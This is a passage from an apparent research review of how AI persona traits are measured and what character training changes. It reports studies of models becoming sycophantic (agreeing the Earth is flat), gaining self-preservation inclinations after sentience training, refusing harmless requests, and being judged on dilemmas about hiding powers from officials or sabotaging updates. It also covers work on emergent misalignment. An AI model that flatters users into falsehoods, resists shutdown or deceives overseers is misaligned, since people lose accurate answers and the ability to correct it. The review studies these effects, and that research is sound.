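The order of the statements matters only because the model can see earlier ones in the same conversation. When Tosato and colleagues compared this set-up with using a new chat for each statement, keeping the earlier questions and answers in view made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters much less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. *CAPE* (2025), another framework for testing model personality, found a similar split. Across temperature settings, including earlier answers made every model more consistent except Llama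 3.1 8B. Maiya and colleagues trained their personas into Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller models, so questionnaire scores for those personas are likely to be unreliable.

Rewording the statements made the larger models less consistent than reordering alone. Asking models to reason before answering usually had the same effect, which Tosato and colleagues attribute to models finding a different justification each time. Answers varied about as much as before when statements that make little sense for a machine were replaced, such as "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects".

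The team also prompted the models to play several characters. The models gave steadier answers as a Buddhist monk than as the ordinary assistant, and less steady ones as a character with schizophrenia. The schizophrenia prompt drew on clinical criteria that include disorganised speech, so erratic answers may portray that character more faithfully. Low retest consistency is a fault only if the description calls for a steady character.

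A test given under neutral conditions can also miss how a model responds to the situation described in the prompt. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that trait scores barely changed over five neutral trials but shifted when the prompt described a place or an event. The shifts were limited in language models used without an agent framework. In the agent framework AutoGen, conscientiousness scores fell by nearly 20 points when the prompt described any of several locations, compared with about 4 to 6 points in another framework, CAMEL.

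### Self-reports and observers in long conversations

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared prompted models' self-reports with observers' ratings. They told seven large models to play someone with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, and included a fourth condition with no persona. Each model wrote an account of a typical working day and filled in a clinical questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three judge models that had not seen the persona's description then rated the account on the observer's version of the same questionnaire. On a sample of 20 accounts, their average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

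The researchers ran each combination of model, persona and prompt wording 50 times, each time in a new conversation, and calculated how much of the variation in scores was associated with each factor.

| Source of variation | Self-report | Observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 6.8% | 7.2% |

These figures suggest that a persona prompt produces much the same character in any of the seven models, but almost any other difference looks small beside the gap between the personas. The low-symptom persona's self-reports averaged 1.2 and the high-symptom persona's averaged 29.0. The moderate persona's self-reports ranged from 7 to 31, which covers most of the scale.

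In a second experiment, the models talked for 18 turns with a partner who only asked neutral questions. The high-symptom persona's self-reported score barely changed, going from 28.2 after six turns to 28.4 after eighteen, while the observers' rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The decline was largest in GPT 5.1 (5.5 points) and smallest in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.6 points).

The observers rated the whole conversation so far, which may hide part of the decline. If they simply averaged over the text, ratings of 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 after 6, 12 and 18 turns would imply a rating of about 11.4 for the last six turns alone, a third lower than for the first six. However, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the conversation may have moved to topics that gave the symptoms less chance to show.

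The model could answer the questionnaire from the description still in its prompt, which explains the steady self-report. A trained persona could differ from a prompted one in both self-reports and manner. In the 15-turn test from *Persona Cartography*, low openness faded under a prompt but lasted under a trained adapter, which suggests that the fading seen here may be partly a weakness of prompting.

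### Cross-examining a persona

In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in the facts a persona gives about its life. They took the idea from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. A questioner model first asks the persona ten questions from a large international survey, such as what year it was born and how many children it has. It then asks 40 more, each based on the answers so far. For example, if a persona claiming to be a professor mentions a course it teaches, the system looks up the course on the web and asks the persona to confirm the match. Finally, the questioner repeats the first ten questions.

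A persona could avoid contradictions by refusing to answer. The score for internal consistency is therefore the harmonic mean of the share of answers that contradict nothing earlier (N) and the share that address the question (C), which is low unless both are high. One system, Consistent LLM, had an N of 0.96 but a C of only 0.20, since most of its answers were evasive or irrelevant. These values give a score of 0.33, while the published score is 0.31 because it is the mean over ten personas. The 63 people who went through the same interview averaged 0.90.

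Kim and colleagues also asked the ten opening questions again in new sessions. The last column of the table shows how consistent the answers were between sessions, where 1 would mean every answer stayed the same.

| System | Source of the persona | Internal consistency | Consistency between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPersona | Prompt or retrieved text | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Human Simulacra | Prompt or retrieved text | 0.79 | 0.87 |
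| Nemotron Personas | Prompt or retrieved text | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Descriptive Persona | Prompt or retrieved text | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Twin-2K-500 | Prompt or retrieved text | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| OpenCharacter | Fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Character.ai | Commercial service, method not public | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Consistent LLM | Fine-tuned model | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Consistent LLM gave a matching answer to only about three questions in ten, although the questions were as basic as when the persona was born. Randomness in choosing words doesn't explain this, because the two fine-tuned systems' scores fell further, to 0.15 and 0.40, when the researchers made them always pick the most likely word and shuffled the questions.

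The comparison can't establish that fine-tuning makes personas less stable. All five prompted systems ran on the same recent Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, while the fine-tuned ones used their own models, so the difference may come from the underlying models. OpenCharacter (a separate project from *Open Character Training*) and Consistent LLM also learned to play many different people from descriptions, rather than having one character trained in as the default.

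The interview also leaves out manner of speech and personality, which are mostly what character training changes. Kim and colleagues excluded them because people vary in both without contradicting themselves. The nonchalant constitution describes nearly nothing but manner, and it gives the assistant no past to be questioned about. Training might even make invented facts less stable. The second stage of Maiya and colleagues' method trains a student model on a thousand accounts of its own backstory. Where those accounts differ, the student learns a range of possible pasts and may describe a different one in a new session.

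### When self-reports and behaviour disagree

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's questionnaire scores predict its behavior. They gave 12 chat models the Big Five Inventory and a test of self-control, followed by tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model was told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then was given the same dilemma with an opposing opinion from the user, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer to agree.

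Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that studies of people predict, close to the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of links ran in the expected direction, but most models did no better than chance.

In the persona experiment, which is more relevant here, a prompt describing an agreeable character strongly raised self-reported agreeableness under all three ways of writing the prompt. It had little or no consistent effect on whether the model gave in to the user. A prompt for self-control likewise changed the model's questionnaire answers but not its behavior in the card game. Giving in to users is one of the main risks of a warm persona, and a developer who checked only the questionnaire could not have told whether the prompt affected it.

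The weak link between self-reported traits and behavior on tasks in ordinary models is partly due to the study's design. Han and colleagues in effect tested whether a model that happened to describe itself as slightly more agreeable under certain settings also gave in more under those settings. Chat models describe themselves in much the same way each time, so their answers vary too little to predict much. Broad traits also predict single acts poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

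In a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, most of the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models about the exact behaviour they were about to test, such as whether the models intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, about as high as in people. Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07.

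In separate conversations, most of the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared, and for sycophancy it collapsed. The models' sycophancy wasn't consistent from one conversation to the next, so no questionnaire could have predicted it. A model that answers questions about caution and then plays cautiously may just be following the text already in the conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues also found that persona prompts made self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't make behaviour match them.

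The questionnaires may also perform poorly because their traits were designed for people. Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, covering things chat models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times in new chats, and their scores were extremely stable. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies.

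The models' self-reports were almost perfectly consistent on retest but barely matched human ratings of their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.09. For caution, the trait on which raters agreed best, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 was far less guarded than the average model in its self-reports, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Only wordiness showed a moderate correlation (0.40), and with 25 models even that could be chance.

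Contreras also had judge models rate the replies. For a broad trait of being responsive and engaged, the models' self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who used a judge model to check a model's self-report could therefore get a reassuring result that people's ratings would not support.

These 25 models were ordinary assistants with no persona prompts. Their character came from post-training, so the gap isn't confined to prompted personas. *Stable Personas* reports a similar result in its no-persona condition, where the models gave themselves an average ADHD score of 14.7 and the observers gave them 2.2.

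Self-reports should be even less informative for personas made with Maiya and colleagues' method, because the model has trained on its own self-descriptions. If it calls itself nonchalant on a questionnaire, that mainly shows that it learned those descriptions. The trait-choice tests and persona classifiers avoid this problem because they use replies to ordinary prompts.

### Why a simpler persona can look more consistent

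A persona whose statements match its behavior may still differ from the intended one. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models prompted to play patients from published cases filled in a symptom questionnaire. For 30% of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 runs gave the same score. But the scores were higher than those of the published cases, and they rose further in four of the five models tested over a longer conversation. When the models played healthy people, their scores stayed near the bottom of the scale, so the exaggeration was specific to the illness.

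That error was visible because the real scores were available. Often they are not, as when a company wants to simulate a customer from a single chat. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, proposed comparing how a persona describes itself with how it behaves. A prompted model rates itself on six traits, including assertiveness and respectfulness. It then chooses what it would do in 30 situations and answers 18 open questions about its conduct, which a judge model scores on the same traits. The consistency score is the correlation between the six self-ratings and the six behavioural scores.

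A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose a persona rates itself 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 3 on the six traits, and its behaviour scores 2.5, 2.75, 3, 3.25, 3.5 and 3. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the behaviour is less extreme than the self-ratings. Lin's concordance coefficient, a stricter measure, is also lower when the scores differ in level or spread, and here it is 0.47. On the open questions, Zhang and colleagues found average correlations of 0.59 to 0.71 in their three datasets, but concordance of only 0.42 to 0.59.

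Zhang and colleagues compared personas built from a raw conversation with personas built from a summary of it. On one set of real chats, consistency across four models ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 with the raw conversation and from 0.87 to 0.90 with a free-text summary. The summary may have made scattered clues easier to use. The researchers also suggest that it may have dropped personal detail, leaving a simpler character that is easier to play.

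A user might be curt when code fails and gracious when asking for help with a eulogy, and a summary might call this person polite. A model given the summary can rate itself polite, act politely everywhere and get a high consistency score. A model given the full conversation might reproduce the curtness too, which would make the portrayal more faithful but lower the score, because its behaviour would fit a single politeness rating less well.

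It is unclear how often this happens. For 75 well-known people and fictional characters, Zhang and colleagues could compare the personas' self-ratings with ratings by a community of fans. Replacing raw dialogue with a summary also improved agreement with the fans' ratings, by 0.01 to 0.09 depending on the model, so simplification can't be the only effect. But with either version, the self-ratings correlated with the fans' ratings at only about 0.30.

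These correlations between self-report and behaviour are much higher than those of Han and colleagues, largely because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues compared widely different traits and personas, and kept the same description in the prompt for every test. They also measured behaviour by asking what the persona would do or has done, which is close to another self-report. Han and colleagues instead gave the model an actual user to disagree with.

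Judge models can also favour simple personas. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* that judges that give one overall score overrate fluent, helpful replies that are out of character. Their hardest test compares each correct match of persona and reply with two near misses, such as a reply written for an extraverted character when the persona is agreeable. GPT-5.4 scored the correct match above both near misses only 45% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random ranking without ties. A pleasant, generic reply can seem to suit many characters, so a model that has lost its persona and gives such replies may still score well.

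Li and colleagues improved on this by scoring the reply's aim, its treatment of the other person and its wording separately. For each, the judge model estimates the probability that the reply fits the persona, and the final score is the average. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would average 0.67 and show that the wording is the problem. With this method, a small Qwen model put the correct match first 68% of the time, up from 37% with a single overall score.

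The method requires only the reply, its context and a description of the persona, so it would work equally well on trained personas. But in the hardest test, each persona was a single trait, such as high agreeableness, rather than a list of statements like the nonchalant constitution.

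## What else changes when a persona is trained

A developer who trains an assistant to be sarcastic usually wants nothing else about it to change. Most of the tests described so far check whether the wanted trait appears and lasts, so they would miss unintended changes. In 2026 several projects looked for such changes and found many. It is harder to tell whether a change comes from the persona itself or from how researchers train and grade it.

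*Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 preprint, reports the broadest search for unintended changes. Maiya and colleagues had trained 11 personas into Qwen 2.5 7B, and the preprint scores each trained model against all 11 constitutions instead of only its own. Of the 121 scores, 11 measure the intended effect of training and the other 110 measure side effects.

### How models score one another

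Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) devised the scoring method in *EigenBench* for traits on which reasonable judges disagree, such as kindness. Two models reply to the same scenario without seeing the constitution. A third model reads the constitution, comments on each reply separately, and then picks the reply that fits the constitution better or declares a tie. It compares the replies in both orders, and if the two verdicts conflict, the program records a tie.

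Judges may read the same constitution differently, so the program does not give each model a single strength. It fits a short list of numbers v_j to each model j, describing how the model behaves, and another list u_i to each judge i, describing what that judge rewards. The judge's opinion of the model is then

s_ij = exp(u_i · v_j)

From these opinions and each judge's tendency to declare ties, the program works out T_ij, the share of judge i's trust that goes to model j. This is roughly the chance that the judge would pick model j's reply as the best if it saw every model's reply at once. The final score t weights each judge by the judge's own score:

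t_j = Σ t_i · T_ij

Only one set of scores satisfies this circular-looking definition and adds up to 1. The program finds it by starting with equal scores and repeating the sum until the scores stop changing. The method gets its name from the fact that t is an eigenvector of T.

Suppose model A assigns trust scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to models A, B and C, model B assigns 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and model C assigns 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A plain average would give them 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, while EigenBench gives them 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29. C scores slightly lower under EigenBench because the 0.5 it assigns itself gets less weight than the 0.2 it receives from each of the others.

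With N models, the program converts each score to points:

points = 1500 + 400 · log₁₀(N · t_j)

The points resemble chess ratings. A gap of d points between two models means that the higher score is 10^(d/400) times the lower one, so a model with a 140-point lead has a score about 2.2 times as high.

Chang and colleagues checked the method in two ways. On a constitution about kindness, the models disagreed with people about as much as people disagreed with one another. They also had 15 models judge each other's answers to graduate-level science questions without an answer key. The resulting ranking was 12 swaps of neighbouring models away from the true one. A random ranking would come that close about once in 200,000 tries.

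The weighting assumes that a model that fits the constitution well is also a good judge of it. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true of kindness but may not be true of plain speaking. The assumption is even stranger for a constitution about malice, because the weighting then gives the most malicious models the most influence.

### Eleven personas against eleven constitutions

Training mostly worked as intended. Trained models scored an average of 156 points higher than the original Qwen on their own constitutions, or about 2.5 times as high. The sycophantic persona gained the most (241 points, to four times the original score), followed by the humorous one (226) and the mathematical one (223).

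The flourishing persona, which the preprint calls "goodness", gained only 15 points on its own constitution. All ten other personas, including the loving one, scored below the original model on that constitution. Training for flourishing also lowered the loving score. The preprint's explanation is that Qwen had already been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, so its goodness score had little room to rise and much more room to fall.

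The wording of the constitution may also contribute. Six of its fifteen statements are about candour and how to interpret requests. One favours replies that avoid "middle" views adopted only to appear balanced. A soothing reply from a loving persona, or an offhand one from a nonchalant persona, could lose points on such statements even if it shows just as much concern for humanity.

The researchers then gave the original Qwen each constitution as a system prompt. This worked well for the humorous, nonchalant, poetic and sarcastic personas but poorly for the others they discuss. The mathematical prompt lowered the mathematical score by 26 points. Qwen scored higher on goodness with the misalignment prompt than with no prompt, because it tended to reject the role. In one scenario, when another AI system asked it to approve falsified training logs, Qwen recommended a transparent review process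 instead.

Prompts fail in different ways on different models. When Chang and colleagues scored the loving persona on Llama 3.1 8B, the original model got 1,426 points, the prompted model 1,579 and the trained model 1,573.

### Did sarcasm make the model malicious?

The most alarming result in the preprint is that the sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original on the constitution for misalignment, while the model trained on that constitution scored only 115 above. The constitution describes an assistant that takes quiet pleasure in harming people and disguises bad advice as help. The link also ran the other way, since the misaligned model gained 52 points on sarcasm. No such link appeared when a prompt made Qwen sarcastic.

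Replies reproduced in the preprint suggest that the judges misread some of the irony. In one scenario, an AI system that manages traffic must decide whether to hide its growing powers from city officials. The sarcastic model called this "becoming an autonomous traffic dictator" and "delightfully Orwellian". Most readers would take that as mockery of the plan, but the judge concluded that the model was recommending it.

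In another scenario, the user asked whether to sabotage an update by inventing technical faults. The sarcastic model told the user to go ahead, saying that nothing suggests a trustworthy AI like making things worse on purpose. The judge wrote that the reply explicitly advocated manipulation, but two of the phrases it quoted as evidence come from the question.

The trained model's replies are flawed because they seldom give a clear recommendation. The prompted model also joked, but when asked whether to shut down an unauthorised health monitor, it began, "Oh, absolutely shut it down!" If a judge can't find a recommendation under the trained model's irony, a user might be confused too, but unclear advice doesn't mean the model wishes people harm.

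Other evidence suggests that sarcasm and malice are connected inside some models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features. The feature most clearly tied to a character represented a toxic persona, and many of the next most important features concerned sarcasm. One of these was most active on long passages of satirical bad advice. Training a model to produce sarcasm might well strengthen such features.

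*Side Effects of Character Training* also scored three versions of a larger Qwen model that other researchers had trained on harmful medical, sporting or financial advice. All three scored higher than the original on both sarcasm and misalignment. Misread irony is a less likely explanation here, because nobody had trained these models to be ironic. However, a judge that rates a reply poorly overall might score it higher on both.

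The connection between sarcasm and malice seems to depend on the model. *Context Awareness*, a blog post, reports further training of the same 11 personas on harmful data. On Llama, sarcasm made the model far more susceptible to that training. On Qwen 2.5 7B, every persona, including the sarcastic one, reduced the rate of seriously misaligned replies. If sarcasm had already made Qwen malicious, one would expect the sarcastic persona to increase that rate.

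The comparison with the misaligned persona is weaker still. The gap between 140 and 115 points is only about 15% in score. It is also unclear which models the preprint tested. The main text describes the released models, which went through both stages of training, but an appendix lists checkpoints from the end of stage one. Maiya and colleagues observed that Llama's misaligned persona often slipped back into an ordinary assistant after stage one. If Qwen's did the same, the sarcastic model may have beaten a persona that was only half trained.

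All of these scores come from one small model and one collection of dilemmas, most of them about AI systems tempted to deceive or disobey people. A sarcastic reply to such a dilemma has to joke about deception, which makes it especially easy to misread. The choice of scenarios also affects other EigenBench scores. When Chang and colleagues replaced questions from an online forum with prompts that volunteers had written for chat models, Grok 4's kindness rating rose by 91 points. The sarcastic Qwen might look much less malicious if people asked it about everyday problems.

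### Prompting a trained persona

In a smaller experiment, the researchers combined training and prompting. They took the loving, sarcastic and misaligned models, gave each of them the prompt for each of the three personas, and scored all nine combinations on the three constitutions. They then calculated how much of the variation came from training:

share due to training = SS_train / (SS_train + SS_prompt)

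Here SS_train is the sum of the squared distances between each trained model's average and the overall average, and SS_prompt is the same sum for the prompts. If the averages for three trained models were 100 points below, equal to and 100 points above the overall average, and the averages for three prompts were 50 points below, equal to and 50 points above it, training would account for 80%.

| Constitution used for scoring | Due to training | Due to prompt |
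|---|---|---|
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Sarcasm | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misalignment | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| All three together | 78.5% | 21.5% |

Chang and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with 79% due to the prompt and 21% to the model. They compared five companies' standard assistants, which presumably differ much less than a loving model does from a malicious one. Such percentages therefore depend on which models and prompts researchers compare.

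The formula also leaves out any way that training changes a prompt's effect. The most encouraging result depends on such a difference, since a loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's bad behaviour, while a misaligned prompt hardly affected the loving model. The scores for each combination of training and prompt support this result, but the percentages can't. The result also doesn't show that loving training protects a model from hostile prompts, because the original Qwen resisted the misaligned prompt too.

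### Raising, lowering and combining traits

*Persona Cartography*, the July 2026 project that adapted the pipeline to the Big Five, treats a persona as a position in a space of traits. Its researchers trained ten adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, one to raise and one to lower each trait. Each adapter shifted its target trait the most but also shifted others.

Since adapters are just changes to the weights, one can multiply them by a number or add them together. If ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the changes for two traits, the combined model uses

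W + c₁ΔW₁ + c₂ΔW₂

Setting the scaling factor c to 1 applies an adapter as trained, 2 doubles it, 0 turns it off and −1 reverses it. Reversing the adapter for high neuroticism had much the same effect as applying the one for low neuroticism. When the researchers combined an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion, each of those traits ended up close to the level its own adapter would have produced alone. Effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

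The researchers also tried five adapters at once, one for each trait. Llama usually lost little general knowledge when their combined strength was below about twice that of a single adapter. Above that, losses were much more likely, though larger models tolerated a higher combined strength.

Scaling up the low-conscientiousness adapter on the model trained only on text from before 1930 made its answer to one question less conscientious, but also changed the answer's length and whom it was about. The question was how to resist returning to a place or habit that proves a distraction. Without the adapter, the model wrote a long paragraph of advice, including hunting and fishing as a cure for gambling. With the adapter at 1.5 times its normal strength, the model wrote mostly about how much it disliked being disturbed. At twice the normal strength, its entire answer was "by not going back."

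In the project's 15-turn conversations, the low-openness adapter kept its effect, while the effect of a system prompt faded. Llama's openness varied a great deal without intervention, so the adapter made the trait steadier as well as lower. The researchers chose openness because they guessed it would reflect how willing a model is to play along with a role, but they did not test that guess directly.

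Changing a personality trait can also change how often a model refuses requests. *Persona Cartography* found this with adapters, and *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found it with steering.

### A control that was not neutral

The project's most useful result may be an accidental one, from a control adapter that the researchers trained to find out what the pipeline does by itself. The adapter's constitution told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. When users wrongly claimed that Llama had made a mistake, the control adapter raised the rate of needless apologies almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did.

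Given the control result, most of the increase in apologies could come from going through the training pipeline at all, rather than from agreeableness. The control constitution may not be neutral, though, since a model that tries to be average in every respect might become more deferential. The researchers could not tell these two causes apart.

The researchers did find signs that the adapters had something in common. When they compared all ten sets of weight changes, one direction separated the original model from every adapted one. This resembles the shared direction in the stage-two adapters of the 134-trait project, which made models speak as a character more often. The researchers hoped that moving the adapters along this direction would produce cleaner ones, but doing so removed the traits as well as the shared part. The shared part may therefore be necessary for expressing a trait,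 in which case subtracting it would also remove the trait.

*Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification*, another blog post, describes an unplanned habit in GPT-4.1, a much larger model. After stage one training with the flourishing constitution, on only 350 examples, the model began to explain, without being asked, how good its motives were. When a user asked how it would feel about being shut down, it said it would accept this for humanity's sake and added, "That's not just words". In a test where users requested harmful help, a classifier found such explanations in all of the model's private notes.

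The author thinks this was predictable, because the teacher has to reason about how each reply fits its character, and some of that reasoning shows in the replies. The habit matches the personal disclaimers Maiya and colleagues noticed in their flourishing Llama. But no control version of GPT-4.1 was trained on a neutral constitution, so the habit could come from the pipeline as easily as from the persona. The author also found the model's replies exaggerated and at times close to incoherent, which suggests the training had gone too far.

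### Effects on general ability

Maiya and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks on the flourishing, loving and misaligned versions of each model to test whether training had reduced general ability. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a word such as "it" refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. ARC Challenge covers school science, and MMLU covers many academic subjects. The table shows each version's change in score from the original model, in percentage points.

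| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Llama, loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama, misaligned | −11.8 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| Qwen, flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen, loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen, misaligned | −19.1 | +7.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
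| Gemma, flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| Gemma, loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Gemma, misaligned | −8.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that persona training has little or no effect on a model's ability unless the persona calls for a change. The misaligned persona does, and its training data included subtly wrong answers to factual questions.

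That conclusion is too generous for the other two personas. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing persona and to 47.4 with the loving one. Each score has a standard error of 1.2, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.7. Both drops are at least four times that size and are unlikely to be due to chance. It is awkward that a persona meant to tell hard truths did worse on a test of truthfulness. Llama's scores fell less, but they fell on all five tests with both personas.

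The drop in Qwen's TruthfulQA score doesn't show that the personas made it less truthful. All three also raised its score by 8 to 11 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and nothing in their constitutions would teach that skill. The test program compared the probabilities the models gave to ready-made answers instead of having them write their own, and training may have changed how Qwen assigns such probabilities in general. That change could have raised one score and lowered the other. Gemma's TruthfulQA score rose slightly with both personas, so any loss isn't universal.

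Someone would have to ask the loving Qwen questions and check its answers to find out whether it is less accurate in conversation. Maiya and colleagues also ran the benchmarks on only three of their eleven personas. They left out the sycophantic one, whose constitution gives it the most obvious reason to say false things.

### Linked traits or artefacts of the method

Under the persona selection model, side effects like these come from traits that usually go together. They could instead come from the training procedure, the teacher's prose or the judges, in which case they would appear with almost any persona.

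One way to separate the two is to train a trait in both directions. If initiative and caution were linked in the model, raising initiative and lowering it should move caution in opposite directions. *Persona Cartography* happens to include such a test. It looked for traits that describe how Llama varies, without relying on human psychology, by having the model fill in a 72-item questionnaire after each of 2,500 conversations. The answers yielded four traits, which the paper calls tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. An adapter trained to raise initiative and another trained to lower it both reduced epistemic caution. This suggests that the drop came from the training procedure rather than a link between the traits, although the adapter for low initiative was weak and poorly targeted.

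Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, ran a more systematic test. They increased 24 traits one at a time in three models, by prompting and by several kinds of training, and measured what happened to the other 23. On average, the unintended changes were about a quarter as large as the intended ones.

As a control, the team fine-tuned the same models on examples designed to bring out no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, a newer relative of the model in the side-effects preprint, the resulting trait shifts were about half the size of a typical side effect. Much of the change was the same whichever trait the team trained. The team predicted the side effects of supervised fine-tuning on one trait by averaging the side effects of training all the others, and these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the actual side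 effects. Predictions based on which traits tend to occur together in people reached only 0.32.

The change that the personas had in common moved Qwen3.5-9B back towards its base model. Fine-tuning seems to undo some of the character that post-training gave the model, whatever the new examples contain. Among other changes, the model showed less concern for the user. Ten different personas all lowered Qwen's goodness score, and a partial loss of its post-trained character would explain this better than ten separate links between traits would.

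Some side effects depend on the trait. Training models to claim that they are sentient made all three more inclined towards self-preservation, by about 1.1 standard deviations on the team's scale. Training on virtue ethics made all three more spiteful, which is surprising. Models trained in the same way also had similar side effects, with a correlation of 0.71.

But the models learned from the same examples, and Hunter and colleagues warn that no example shows one trait alone. A reply written to show virtue may also contain moral condemnation, and a model trained on it would learn both. In an earlier version of the experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on replies from three teachers. With two of them, Llama's traits clearly moved towards the teacher's, and with the third the relationship was no better than chance. A link between two traits may therefore come from the teacher that wrote the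 data, in which case a different student trained on the same data would show it too.

Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is right about the direction of change but leaves much unexplained, including why supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same trait had rather different side effects. That seems fair for most of the evidence. The general loss of goodness and the needless apologies look mainly like effects of the procedure. The link between sarcasm and malice probably has some basis in the models, but the judges' misreadings make its size impossible to estimate. It would help to repeat the preprint's experiment with the addition of a Qwen model trained on a neutral constitution and human readers who say what each sarcastic reply recommends.

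## Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate?

If the persona selection model is right, training a model to be warm may also make it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. After warm training, the models' error rates on factual questions rose by about 7 percentage points, and the models usually did even worse when the user had stated a false belief. Six months later, another team trained smaller models on conversations from the same source without making the replies warmer, and accuracy fell by about as much. Training for warmth probably does reduce accuracy, but some of the apparent effect can come from fine-tuning itself.

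### How the models became warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations, split equally among six categories, including factual questions, creative writing and requests that ChatGPT had refused. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 3,667 replies in these conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged.

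The rewriting prompt appears in an earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The prompt instructs GPT-4o to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, reassure them, use informal language and the word "we", and validate their feelings.

The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. This method is much simpler than that of Maiya and colleagues because it uses no constitution, preference pairs or introspective text.

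To measure warmth, they used a score called SocioT Warmth. GPT-2, a small and old language model, estimates how likely a reply is after phrases such as "My friend said" and after phrases such as "The stranger said". In outline,

warmth = log P(reply | "My friend said") − log P(reply | "The stranger said")

The full version also uses lovers, mentors and idols on the warm side, and enemies, examiners and dictators on the cold side. On 1,500 prompts kept out of training, all five models' scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore compared each original model with the version trained for two passes.

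People also rated the trained models' replies as warmer, which is more convincing than the SocioT Warmth score. The later reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), checked several automatic measures against human ratings of empathy. SocioT Warmth matched human judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o.

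### What the researchers asked

The researchers took 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and used a fourth set of 125 questions about conspiracy theories and similar disinformation. They reworded the medical questions to sound as if a worried relative were asking, so that "A 15-year-old boy presents with" became "My brother, a 15-year-old".

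The models gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded leniently, counting an answer as correct if any part of it matched the right one. On a sample of 235 answers, GPT-4o's grades agreed with one human rater's 90% of the time and with another's 86% of the time.

The researchers asked each question alone and with each of eight kinds of personal remark, which expressed an emotion, a relationship with the model, or how much the answer mattered. They also repeated all nine versions with a false belief added.

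In the paper's illustration, a user asks whether the Earth is flat and adds both an expression of sadness, "I'm feeling down about everything lately," and a mistaken belief, "I think the Earth is flat." The original model replies that there may be a misunderstanding and that the Earth is a sphere. The warm model offers sympathy, then says, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

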